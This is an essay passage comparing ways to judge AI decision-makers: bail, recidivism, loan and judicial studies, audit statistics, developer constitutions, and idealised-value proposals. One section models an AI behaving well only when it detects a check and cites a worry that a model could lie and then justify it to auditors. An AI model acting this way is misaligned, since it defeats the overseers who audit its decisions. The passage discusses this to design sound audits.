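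*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. We can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so one of the paper's methods relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach judges more or less by chance. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. We know how all 90 behaved. If we suppose that the ten the model rates riskiest had been detained instead, 80 remain, as many as the strict judges released. If ten of the model's 80 missed court and 13 of the strict judges' 80 did, the model's decisions were better. The method only works for a model that detains at least as many people as the most lenient judges do.

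According to a digest by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US government agency, using the model's predictions could reduce failures to appear by 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or reduce detention by 42 per cent without more failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that using the model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. These figures come from simulations, since no court let the model decide.

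A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, a judge saw a recommendation based mainly on the arrestee's age and criminal history. The judge could require cash bail or release the person without payment.

Random assignment gives another way to deal with the missing outcomes, because the share of people who would behave well if released without payment should be the same in both halves. Suppose that when the judge sees the recommendation, 60 in every 100 people are released without payment and behave well, and that when she doesn't, 57 are. She must then be imposing needless bail on three fewer people in every 100 when she sees the recommendation, even though the total number of needless bail orders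 is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Her decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when she had not seen it, and seeing it reduced this by 5.6 percentage points. Following the recommendation automatically would probably have led to more needless bail. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions worse.

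The two studies used different algorithms in different courts, so they do not contradict each other. Both are consistent with the performance view, which is that we should measure how well an algorithm does, whether or not it turns out to outperform the judge. The trial shows that we still have to make a value judgment after measuring. For failures to appear, the judge alone was clearly preferable to the automatic recommendation only if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed court.

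### Language models on real decisions

Research on recidivism, or reoffending, allows a more direct comparison of agreement with accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in an experiment that ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated that result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was particularly large when people did not immediately learn whether each prediction had been right.

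Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) then added language models to the comparison in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, first titled *How Aligned are Generative Models to Humans in High-Stakes Decision-Making?* They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid had already asked online workers the same question, with 20 workers judging each defendant, so Mallari and colleagues could compare the models with the workers' majority vote.

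The models gave the same answer as the workers 83 to 87 per cent of the time, but agreed with COMPAS only 60 to 67 per cent of the time. Yet they were no more accurate than either. They also overpredicted reoffending, most of all for Hispanic defendants, while the workers and COMPAS came close to the true rate of 47.6 per cent. When the researchers told the models the COMPAS score, the models agreed with COMPAS more often and became more accurate.

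This is useful evidence that a model can agree with people about most cases without deciding well. However, the workers were not judges, and the records count new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes. The models also received wording taken from the human experiment, so they might have done better with a different prompt.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model's criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers treat this as a conservative test of accuracy, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. The result is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. If all the judges were too harsh on burglars, a model that matched their average would also be too harsh but would still get an excellent score.

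Evidence that language models make real decisions well is still limited. The bail and recidivism studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be considerably more accurate. On the performance view, a bank should test the model it plans to use rather than rely on either study's results.

### How a task audit works

To test a model on small loans, the bank should start with a random sample of the applications the model would actually receive, including the messy ones. The sample should be private, because a language model may have been trained on published cases such as the Broward County records, which have been public for years. The bank also needs outcomes for people it would normally refuse. It could use Kleinberg's comparison of lenient and strict deciders, or lend to a small random share of these applicants and see who repays.

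Next, the bank removes traits that should not matter, such as race, and checks how the decisions change. Other details, such as a postcode, may still reveal the trait. Removing a trait may also make decisions less accurate. Mallari and colleagues tested models with and without the defendant's race, and the models were usually more accurate with it, though the pattern varied between models and groups.

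The bank then changes only one trait at a time. It might submit 1,000 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Suppose the model approves 50 only under the man's name and 20 only under the woman's. Using a woman's name has then reduced approvals by 30. The bank should also submit identical applications twice, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If 40 of those decisions change, 20 in each direction, randomness could explain many of the 70 changes in the name test but not the gap of 30 approvals.

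The effect of irrelevant additions is worth testing too. When Mallari and colleagues added a photo to each defendant's description, the models' predictions changed. A blank placeholder image changed them in much the same way, so the mere presence of an image seems to have affected the predictions. A survey of the models' opinions would be unlikely to reveal this.

Finally, the bank scores the decisions against repayment and compares the model with its loan officers and its existing formula. For each group, it should count wrongly rejected applicants separately from wrongly approved ones, because two groups can have the same overall accuracy but different numbers of each mistake. In this invented example, each group has 800 applicants who would repay and 200 who would default.

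| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Defaulters accepted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Decisions that were correct | 84% | 84% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but a borrower in group B who would repay is one and a half times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. The bank still has to decide whether repayment is the right outcome to score, and how much each kind of mistake matters.

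If the bank finds a problem and changes its instructions to the model, it needs to repeat the audit. Mallari and colleagues told the models that discrimination was illegal and that they should ignore protected characteristics, an approach that had reduced bias in earlier tests on Anthropic's Claude. The instructions sometimes helped GPT-4o, but Llama then predicted far fewer reoffenders and became less accurate in almost every test. The audit's results may therefore be out of date after any change to the model, its instructions or its inputs.

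Performance is also hard to measure for small groups. The 1,000 defendants in the recidivism study included only seven Asian people and one Native American, so the researchers did not report results for those groups. A bank could collect extra cases from small groups, but it may not have enough.

### What a clean record can rule out

The same shortage of cases affects rare failures, even when the model has made no mistakes at all. Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n test cases without a failure is

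(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, 100 clean cases rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, and 1,000 clean cases rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. If the model fails once during the test, the bank needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

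At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a model that decides a million cases a year would fail 100 times. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. A bank that samples at random would need about 1.5 million applications to get the same assurance about a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones and that someone notices every failure.

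A large bank can collect records of 30,000 loan decisions, but a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane has far fewer cases to draw on. If a model had advised on ten evacuations and been right every time, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. It may also be unclear afterwards whether the advice was right, because nobody knows how many people would have died if they had stayed.

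Supporters of the performance view could reply that the mayor can simulate the decision. Engineers could build 30,000 artificial hurricanes and see what the model recommends. But suppose the simulator never produces a certain kind of situation, and such situations make up a share d of real cases. Even after a clean test, the real failure rate could be as high as about

3 / n + d.

If d is 1 per cent, simulating more hurricanes cannot bring the limit below 1 per cent. The simulator's builders may also have no good way to estimate d, because it comes from what they failed to think of.

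Staged release adds real cases to the evidence about a model's performance. At first the model decides alongside staff and its answers have no effect. Then it handles decisions that are easy to reverse, and later more serious ones. A bank that decides 200 loans a day would collect 30,000 cases in 150 days, and could stop early if the results were bad. This works well for loans but less well for evacuations, because a good record on road closures doesn't reliably show how well the model would decide whether to empty a city.

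Human review can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If 3,000 clean cases limit failures to one in 1,000, and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, about one failure per 10,000 cases gets through. But the bank has to measure how many failures reviewers catch, perhaps by planting some. The Wisconsin trial gives reason for doubt, since Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did not necessarily override the recommendations correctly. Reviewers may also have only minutes to decide on an evacuation.

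These methods probably answer the objection for decisions that are common or reversible. For rare, irreversible decisions, people must rely on indirect evidence, such as how the model reasons, how it has behaved in related work and what it values. Its opinions may then be worth knowing. But the shortage of cases weakens that evidence too, because there are too few to show how often models with the right opinions make correct decisions about, for example, evacuations.

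## The case for judging conduct in the role

Many of the people who appear in a judge's court would vote against the party she supports, but most of them accept her authority. They expect her to hear both sides, apply the law, give reasons for her decision and stay out of cases in which she has a personal interest. If she gets the law wrong, a higher court can reverse her, and if she takes bribes, she can lose her job. We treat doctors and civil servants in much the same way. Supporters of the conduct view think we should trust an AI model on similar terms, if it keeps to the duties and limits of its role and someone can correct or remove it when it doesn't.

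Good conduct is different from both agreement and accuracy. A judge who owns shares in a company might tell nobody, hear a lawsuit against the company and rule in its favour. Even if the ruling was legally correct and the losing side shared all her political opinions, that side could fairly demand a new hearing, because she should never have taken the case. A test that only scored her rulings as right or wrong would give her credit for a correct ruling here.

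### Integrity and authority

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They think it depends on how one sees the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the relevant task, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. Someone applying for benefits may not know how skilled the officer is, or whether she cares about him, but he can still trust her to follow the rules and treat him like everyone else.

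The agreement view is partly right, because if an official's principles must be acceptable, people have to agree with him about some things. An official who always gave jobs to his cousins would be following a principle consistently, but few people would say he had integrity. But the principles people need to agree on are mostly about how to do the job. People who disagree about the death penalty can agree that a judge should not take gifts from either side.

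The philosopher David Estlund argues that skill isn't enough either. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. An argument that moves from knowledge to power needs another premise, which Estlund thinks must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so nobody can justify putting particular experts in charge just by pointing to their expertise.

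If Estlund is right, predicting hurricanes better than the mayor does not give a model the right to order an evacuation. His objection also applies to CivAI's proposal, because sharing most residents' opinions would not give the model that right either. Someone with authority would have to assign the model its role and be able to take it away.

But Estlund is writing about political power, which people cannot easily escape. His objection matters less when a doctor asks a model for a second opinion on a scan, since she can ignore the answer. He also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. His argument therefore supports testing a model's conduct as well as its performance.

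### Norms that fit the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a role to AI. It criticises the common practice of training AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, and much of the criticism also applies to matching people's opinions. Preferences depend on context, change over time and sometimes adapt to bad circumstances. A man might ask an assistant at midnight to send his brother an angry letter, and wish the next morning that it hadn't. The assistant can't use his preferences alone to decide which of them to serve, so it needs another standard.

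Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI by the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. It helps them make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, respects the values behind their requests, and may refuse to harm other people. By this standard, the assistant should perhaps draft the letter and suggest waiting until morning to send it.

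The difficulty grows when a system serves many people. One proposal is to maximise a weighted sum of how well each outcome x suits each person:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The economist John Harsanyi proved that a decision-maker must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities if it always follows preferences that everyone shares, and if it and all the people meet certain conditions of rational choice. But such a sum can favour the majority at someone's expense. Suppose nine tenants would each gain 1 unit of utility from evicting a tenth without a hearing, and he would lose 8. With equal weights, the eviction produces a net gain of 1. A norm that nobody loses a home without a hearing would rule it out.

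Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms for each kind of system. These norms could differ a lot. A model working for a defence lawyer should look for the best arguments on one side, while a model working for a judge should not. Either model's opinion of the death penalty would matter only if it affected this work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers already do something like judging a model by the standards of its role, without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. They are applying a standard for assistants, which has little to do with their own wishes as users. This seems right about the instructions raters receive, though their own opinions may still influence how they apply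 them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim to have a decisive argument for it.

Law could supply some of the norms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explores how to design AI systems that follow appropriate legal rules, principles and methods. In a democracy, accountable institutions have already written these rules, and courts have methods for applying them to unclear cases. But the law permits many things we would not want an official to do, such as being rude to applicants.

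### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe the role they want their models to play. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. The document, published on 21 January 2026, lists several Claude models among its contributors. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data.

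Askell and colleagues want Claude to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral rather than loaded words, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. By default, Claude should also keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself, as most professionals who serve the public do. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the 2025 version, which include instructions to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. OpenAI labels both as user-level, so a user can ask for something different. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive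 or disingenuous to imply that a model can give important context while avoiding controversy.

A model that follows either document will often decline to say how it would vote. CivAI's forced-choice questions make it answer, so they may reveal opinions that it would keep out of its ordinary work. But a civil servant who never mentions immigration at work can still be slower to process immigrants' files. Staying silent about an opinion doesn't prevent it from affecting decisions, so a hospital or bank would still have to examine what the model does.

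The Decoder reports that Anthropic moved from a list of separate principles to explaining why certain behaviour matters, and kept rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions. For example, it says a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics could backfire. Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment in new situations instead. A model that uses judgment has to draw on some values, so even people who care mainly about Claude's conduct have reason to care about those values.

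### Models in the judge's seat

A series of experiments compares the conduct of models with that of real judges. In the first, *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Kloehn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. They varied whether an earlier ruling, or precedent, supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

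In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task from an earlier experiment with professional judges and law students. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of both the model and the students, and sympathy did not. Sympathy influenced the professional judges, while precedent had much less effect on them. The experiment had only about eight judges for each combination of precedent and sympathy, so it gives at best a rough idea of how judges behave.

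Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude drafted a summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Posner and Saran lightly edited. Claude wrote that a model like this could be valuable where rules should be applied strictly and emotion might cloud a person's judgment. Posner and Saran added that they doubted there are many such cases.

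Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Two people from the same state had an accident in another state, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. A Wyoming court should use the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court should use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which side was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

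The judges followed the law in only 52 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 followed it in all of them. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech magazine article, gives the results for the other models that Posner and Saran tested:

| Decider | Cases in which it followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
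| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Someone could score 50 per cent without guessing by always applying the law of the place of the accident, which would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary also called *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, say that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to use this older rule, so habit may explain part of the judges' low score.

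### Whether the models were better judges

If good conduct means following the law and ignoring irrelevant facts, GPT-5 behaved better than the judges. Posner and Saran are not convinced that this made it a better judge. They suggest that experienced judges depart from rules to avoid unjust results, which may be a strength rather than a weakness. In a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", pointing out that they also apply the law rigidly.

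The experiments give this suggestion only limited support. In the accident case, the judges ignored the law about half the time, but their decisions did not favour the more sympathetic side. They may have been trying to avoid some other kind of injustice, especially under the South Dakota standard, which leaves more room for discretion. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the study, also notes a flaw in the original design. The two courts' doctrines differed in content as well as form, so a judge who seemed to be resisting a flexible standard might have preferred the law of the place of the accident.

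Sympathy can also make judges less fair. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes an experiment in which judges considered whether a jail could strip-search all new inmates. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than a man arrested for a violent crime. The judges knew their ruling would apply to every inmate, so it is hard to defend this difference as mercy towards a deserving individual.

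Most people would not want the law students to be judges, but this could be because the students have never run a trial or assessed a witness. A model's resemblance to them in one experiment does not show that following precedent is a fault. The experiments show fairly well that some models apply a clear rule more consistently than judges do. They provide less evidence about cases in which the rule is unclear.

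### When the rules run out

The most serious difficulty for the conduct view is that two officials can both keep to their role and reach opposite decisions. A US appeals judge once asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A judge could answer either way while listening to both sides, giving reasons and taking no bribes. Both answers would pass a test of conduct, so the judge's own values or habits of thought have to settle the matter. This is the agreement view's point about discretion, and the conduct view does not resolve it.

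Using a model does not remove this discretion. Pruss and Allen argue that judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a legal text still have to make discretionary decisions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner considers an old dispute over whether a contract is a promise one ought to keep or an option to pay damages instead, and argues that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgment. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, but his argument does not depend on that. Models also seem less steady on questions of meaning than GPT-5 was on the accident case. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found their legal interpretations unstable and out of step with human judgments.

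Supporters of the conduct view can reply that a role also includes duties for unclear cases. An official can say that the rule doesn't settle the question, treat similar cases alike, and pass the decision to someone with more authority. A benefits office might let a model approve claims that clearly meet the rules and require it to refer the rest to a person. Suppose the rules give more money to people who live alone, and a claimant's brother is sleeping on her sofa while she recovers from surgery. The model would refer her claim to an officer the public can hold responsible.

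This seems a good answer for an office where most claims are routine. It works less well for kidney allocation or an evacuation, where few cases may be routine and there may be no time to refer the rest. It also assumes the model can tell which cases are unclear, and a model that confidently applied the rule about living alone would never refer the claim.

### Who defines the role

People also disagree about what a role requires, such as whether a good doctor would ever help a dying patient end her life. Professional reticence has the same problem, because someone has to decide which questions are contested enough to need it. If a model stays neutral on abortion but not on slavery, its developer has decided that only abortion is contested enough. Nearly everyone would accept that decision, but they would disagree about many other questions.

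The companies currently draw most of these lines themselves. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, praises the constitution's transparency but notes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and of businesses that build on Claude. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that Anthropic does not say who must approve changes to the constitution. A judge cannot rewrite the law that governs her court and, unlike Claude, does not work for a company that can.

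One reply is that people who disagree about outcomes often agree about procedures, such as rules on gifts to judges, so they might agree on a role for a model even if they never agreed on what it should believe. Publishing the role also helps because, as Anthropic points out, it lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. But people learn from it only what the company has decided, and the Pentagon's complaint about Claude's constitution shows that even a government department may reject that. OpenAI has surveyed the public about how models should behave, but a survey falls short of the negotiated agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

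### Reasons, appeals and unobserved conduct

We can judge an official partly by the reasons she gives, but Posner said in his lecture that it isn't clear whether the legal arguments a model writes motivated its decisions. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects similarly that judges owe their legitimacy to giving reasons, and a model can imitate reasons without reasoning. Posner noted that human judges do not always put their real motives in their opinions either, and models learn from those opinions.

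Written reasons are useful even if they are insincere. A higher court can check whether a judge's reasons justify a decision without knowing what the judge was thinking. A model's reasons also allow a test that would be hard to run on a judge. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is missed payments, the bank can remove them and submit the application again. If the model still rejects it, the stated reason was probably incomplete or false.

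An appeal helps only if whoever hears it can make different mistakes from the original decider. A person or a very different model might catch nine in ten of a model's bad decisions, while a second copy of the same model might catch almost none because it would find the same bad arguments convincing. The threat of removal can discourage a judge from taking bribes, but there may be no similar way to deter a model, so the people who deploy it have to face the threat instead.

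A model might also behave well only when it detects that someone is checking. Suppose it breaks its duties in a share q of decisions when it thinks nobody is looking, and behaves perfectly when it recognises a check. If it recognises a share w of the test cases, the rate of misconduct that the testers see is

(1 − w) × q.

With q at 10 per cent and w at 90 per cent, the testers see misconduct in only 1 per cent of cases. A larger test of the same kind would not correct this, because it would only measure the 1 per cent more precisely.

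If a bank is concerned that a model will behave better when it is being checked, it can examine a random sample of the model's past decisions. The model made those decisions before the bank chose the sample, so it cannot have behaved better in them than in the rest. By the rule of three, if the model breaches its duties in 1 per cent of decisions, a sample of 300 will probably include a breach. The auditors still have to recognise the breach, which may be difficult if the model is good at making its decisions look proper.

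Researchers can also check human judges across many cases. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) analyses 112,312 civil cases from US district courts since 1880. Because courts assign these cases at random, the mix of cases should not explain large differences between judges. The paper finds that a small but significant group of judges rely on factors that should not matter. People had trusted judges to keep to their role, and it took a very large set of records to show that some did not.

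Misconduct is harder to establish when a model has discretion. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter worries that if Anthropic caught Claude doing something suspicious, Claude could give a complicated justification, such as having lied to prevent a catastrophe. Enough staff might believe it that the company would never conclude that something had gone wrong. This is an argument for a few firm rules that allow no such excuse, even for a model that otherwise uses its judgment. A rule against lying to auditors, for example, makes a breach easy to identify whatever the model says about its motives.

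An audit after the fact comes too late to correct a bad evacuation order. Before letting a model order an evacuation, a city would have to require a person's approval or find other evidence of how the model behaves when it has no sign that anyone is checking.

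## The case against human opinion as the standard

Requiring a person's approval makes a model safer only if that person can recognise a bad decision. In the American South of the early 1950s, most white officials would have approved a bus company's rule that black passengers sit at the back. A model that shared their opinions would have enforced the rule, and those officials would have found nothing wrong when they checked its work. People who reject human opinion as the standard think that we are probably making similar mistakes now, and that a model that shared our opinions would make them too.

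### Moral error

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what a very powerful AI should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) asks whether we will "look like barbarians" to people a few years from now. He points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and that some common practice of ours may be just as bad. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

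This argument does not need to assume that today's opinions are right, which would be inconsistent with telling us not to trust them. Most white Americans in 1800 thought interracial marriage was wrong, and most Americans now do not. They cannot both be right, so at least one large majority has been badly mistaken about a serious moral question. Someone who thinks morality is whatever a society accepts could deny that either majority was mistaken, but would also have to deny that abolishing slavery was an improvement.

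Requiring a model to share our opinions limits how good it can be. If people are right about 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always agrees with them will be right about 80 per cent too. A model that is right about 95 per cent has to disagree with them about at least 15 per cent. This doesn't show that any particular model would do better than people, since a model that rejected the opinions of 1950 could have adopted worse ones.

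Mistakes about facts are easier to identify. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists five subjects on which experts largely agree and parts of the public disagree with them: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination. A model that matched public opinion on these subjects would repeat some errors that experts could correct.

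Dentists can't tell a town how much to value individual choice when it decides whether to put fluoride in everyone's water. Experts in ethics can't settle that either, because they disagree with each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as patients who refuse treatment. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated what its own trainer would advise, and a hospital that used it would have replaced the public's opinions with one person's.

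### What people would want if they knew more

Another substitute is to keep people's values but correct their factual mistakes. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. To find his informed preference, we work out what he wanted, correct his false belief, and ask what he would then have chosen. A hospital could do the same for a patient who refuses an operation because she has misread the survival figures.

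Informed preferences would not have fixed the buses, because an official could have known every relevant fact and still wanted black passengers at the back. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tries to correct people's values as well. By "volition" he means what someone would want after certain improvements. An AI would estimate humanity's volition roughly as follows:

1. It works out what people would want if they knew more, as with Fred and the boxes.
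2. It allows for longer and better thinking. Fred might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but a week's thought would show him a simpler way.
3. It makes people more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, though really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
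4. It models how people would influence each other as they grew up together, since nobody forms their values alone.
5. It looks for wishes on which the improved people agree, and acts on those. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen.

Yudkowsky was still changing his mind about the last step when he published the essay, and thought its rules might not belong in the initial design. He also suggests three measures of how far to trust an estimate. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

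Nobody knows how to carry out these steps, and Yudkowsky intended them for an AI that could model human minds in detail. He warns people against trying anything so ambitious on each other, because our predictions are unreliable and we like to meddle in other people's lives. He thinks that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept that. The same caution seems right for any model a hospital could use today.

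### When idealisations disagree

Even a perfect simulation might not give a single answer. A member of the kidney committee might be unsure how much a patient's children should count. One improved version of her, who has read every study of children who lost a parent, might think children should count heavily. Another, who has spent a year on the dialysis ward with childless patients, might think they should not count at all. Both know more than she does now. Each would probably choose herself as the better guide, and to consult a third version, we would first have to decide how to improve that one.

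Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, though he thinks they might also converge. He does not mind which endpoint we reach as long as it is a good place to live. A patient who would have received a kidney under the other definition would find that harder to accept.

*On the limits of idealized values* discusses the more general view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. It raises problems of circularity and indeterminacy, both of which appear in the committee example, and concludes that without strong empirical assumptions, idealised values are poorly suited as an authoritative standard. Convergence is presumably one such assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds. Until someone does, whoever builds the system has to choose the idealisation, and their own opinions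 will affect that choice.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice, whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as her constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for what she judges best. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. Fulay and colleagues simulated both roles with the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

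GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Each model then voted for each person on the five subjects with expert consensus and on ten contested ones, including immigration, abortion, the minimum wage and universal healthcare. Every policy had two opposite wordings.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person, in the short term and in the long term. The researchers combined the two scores for each option,

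value = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score,

and counted a vote for the option with the higher value. The weight w says how much the short term matters. In another version, the model scored six five-year periods, and later periods counted for less. If each period counted half as much as the one before, the sixth would count 1/32 as much as the first.

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a no vote higher in the short term (75 to 55) and a yes vote higher in the long term (70 to 50). The trustee's vote therefore changes to yes once the long term gets more than half the weight.

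The weights do not explain every change. Margaret, a Republican in poor health, has a daughter and grandchildren to support. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it gave yes scores of 85 and 90 and no scores of 50 and 40, so it would vote yes whatever the weights. The vote changed because the model was asked what would be good for her instead of what she would say.

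Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter, and called this the model's default. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the default. The trustee in the table gives most weight to the long term.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
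| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

All four models favoured more immigration by default. On average across the models, 59 per cent of delegates' votes supported more immigration, compared with 92 per cent of trustees' votes. The difference between delegates and trustees was largest for Republicans. On contested policies, votes cast on Republicans' behalf matched the models' default 19 per cent of the time under a delegate and nearly 62 per cent under a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. The difference was also larger for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes.

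On the subjects where experts agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to almost 100. Across these subjects, agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but fell for GPT-4o mini.

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can promote people's welfare where the evidence is clear, but risk paternalism and bias where it is not. The claim about risk is better supported than the claim about welfare. On the five consensus subjects, the models' defaults already matched the experts, except for Claude Sonnet's answer to one wording about genetically modified food. A trustee that voted for its own default would therefore also have moved towards the experts. To tell whether a trustee follows the evidence or its default, one would need to test it on several questions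 where its default is wrong and see whether it votes against that default.

Some of the trustees' votes also contradicted each other. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o mini voted almost unanimously to allow genetically modified food or almost unanimously to ban it. It did the same with raising tariffs and keeping them low. A tendency to score "yes" highly could explain this and could have exaggerated some of the other changes. It probably does not explain the immigration result, because three of the four models moved towards their default on both wordings.

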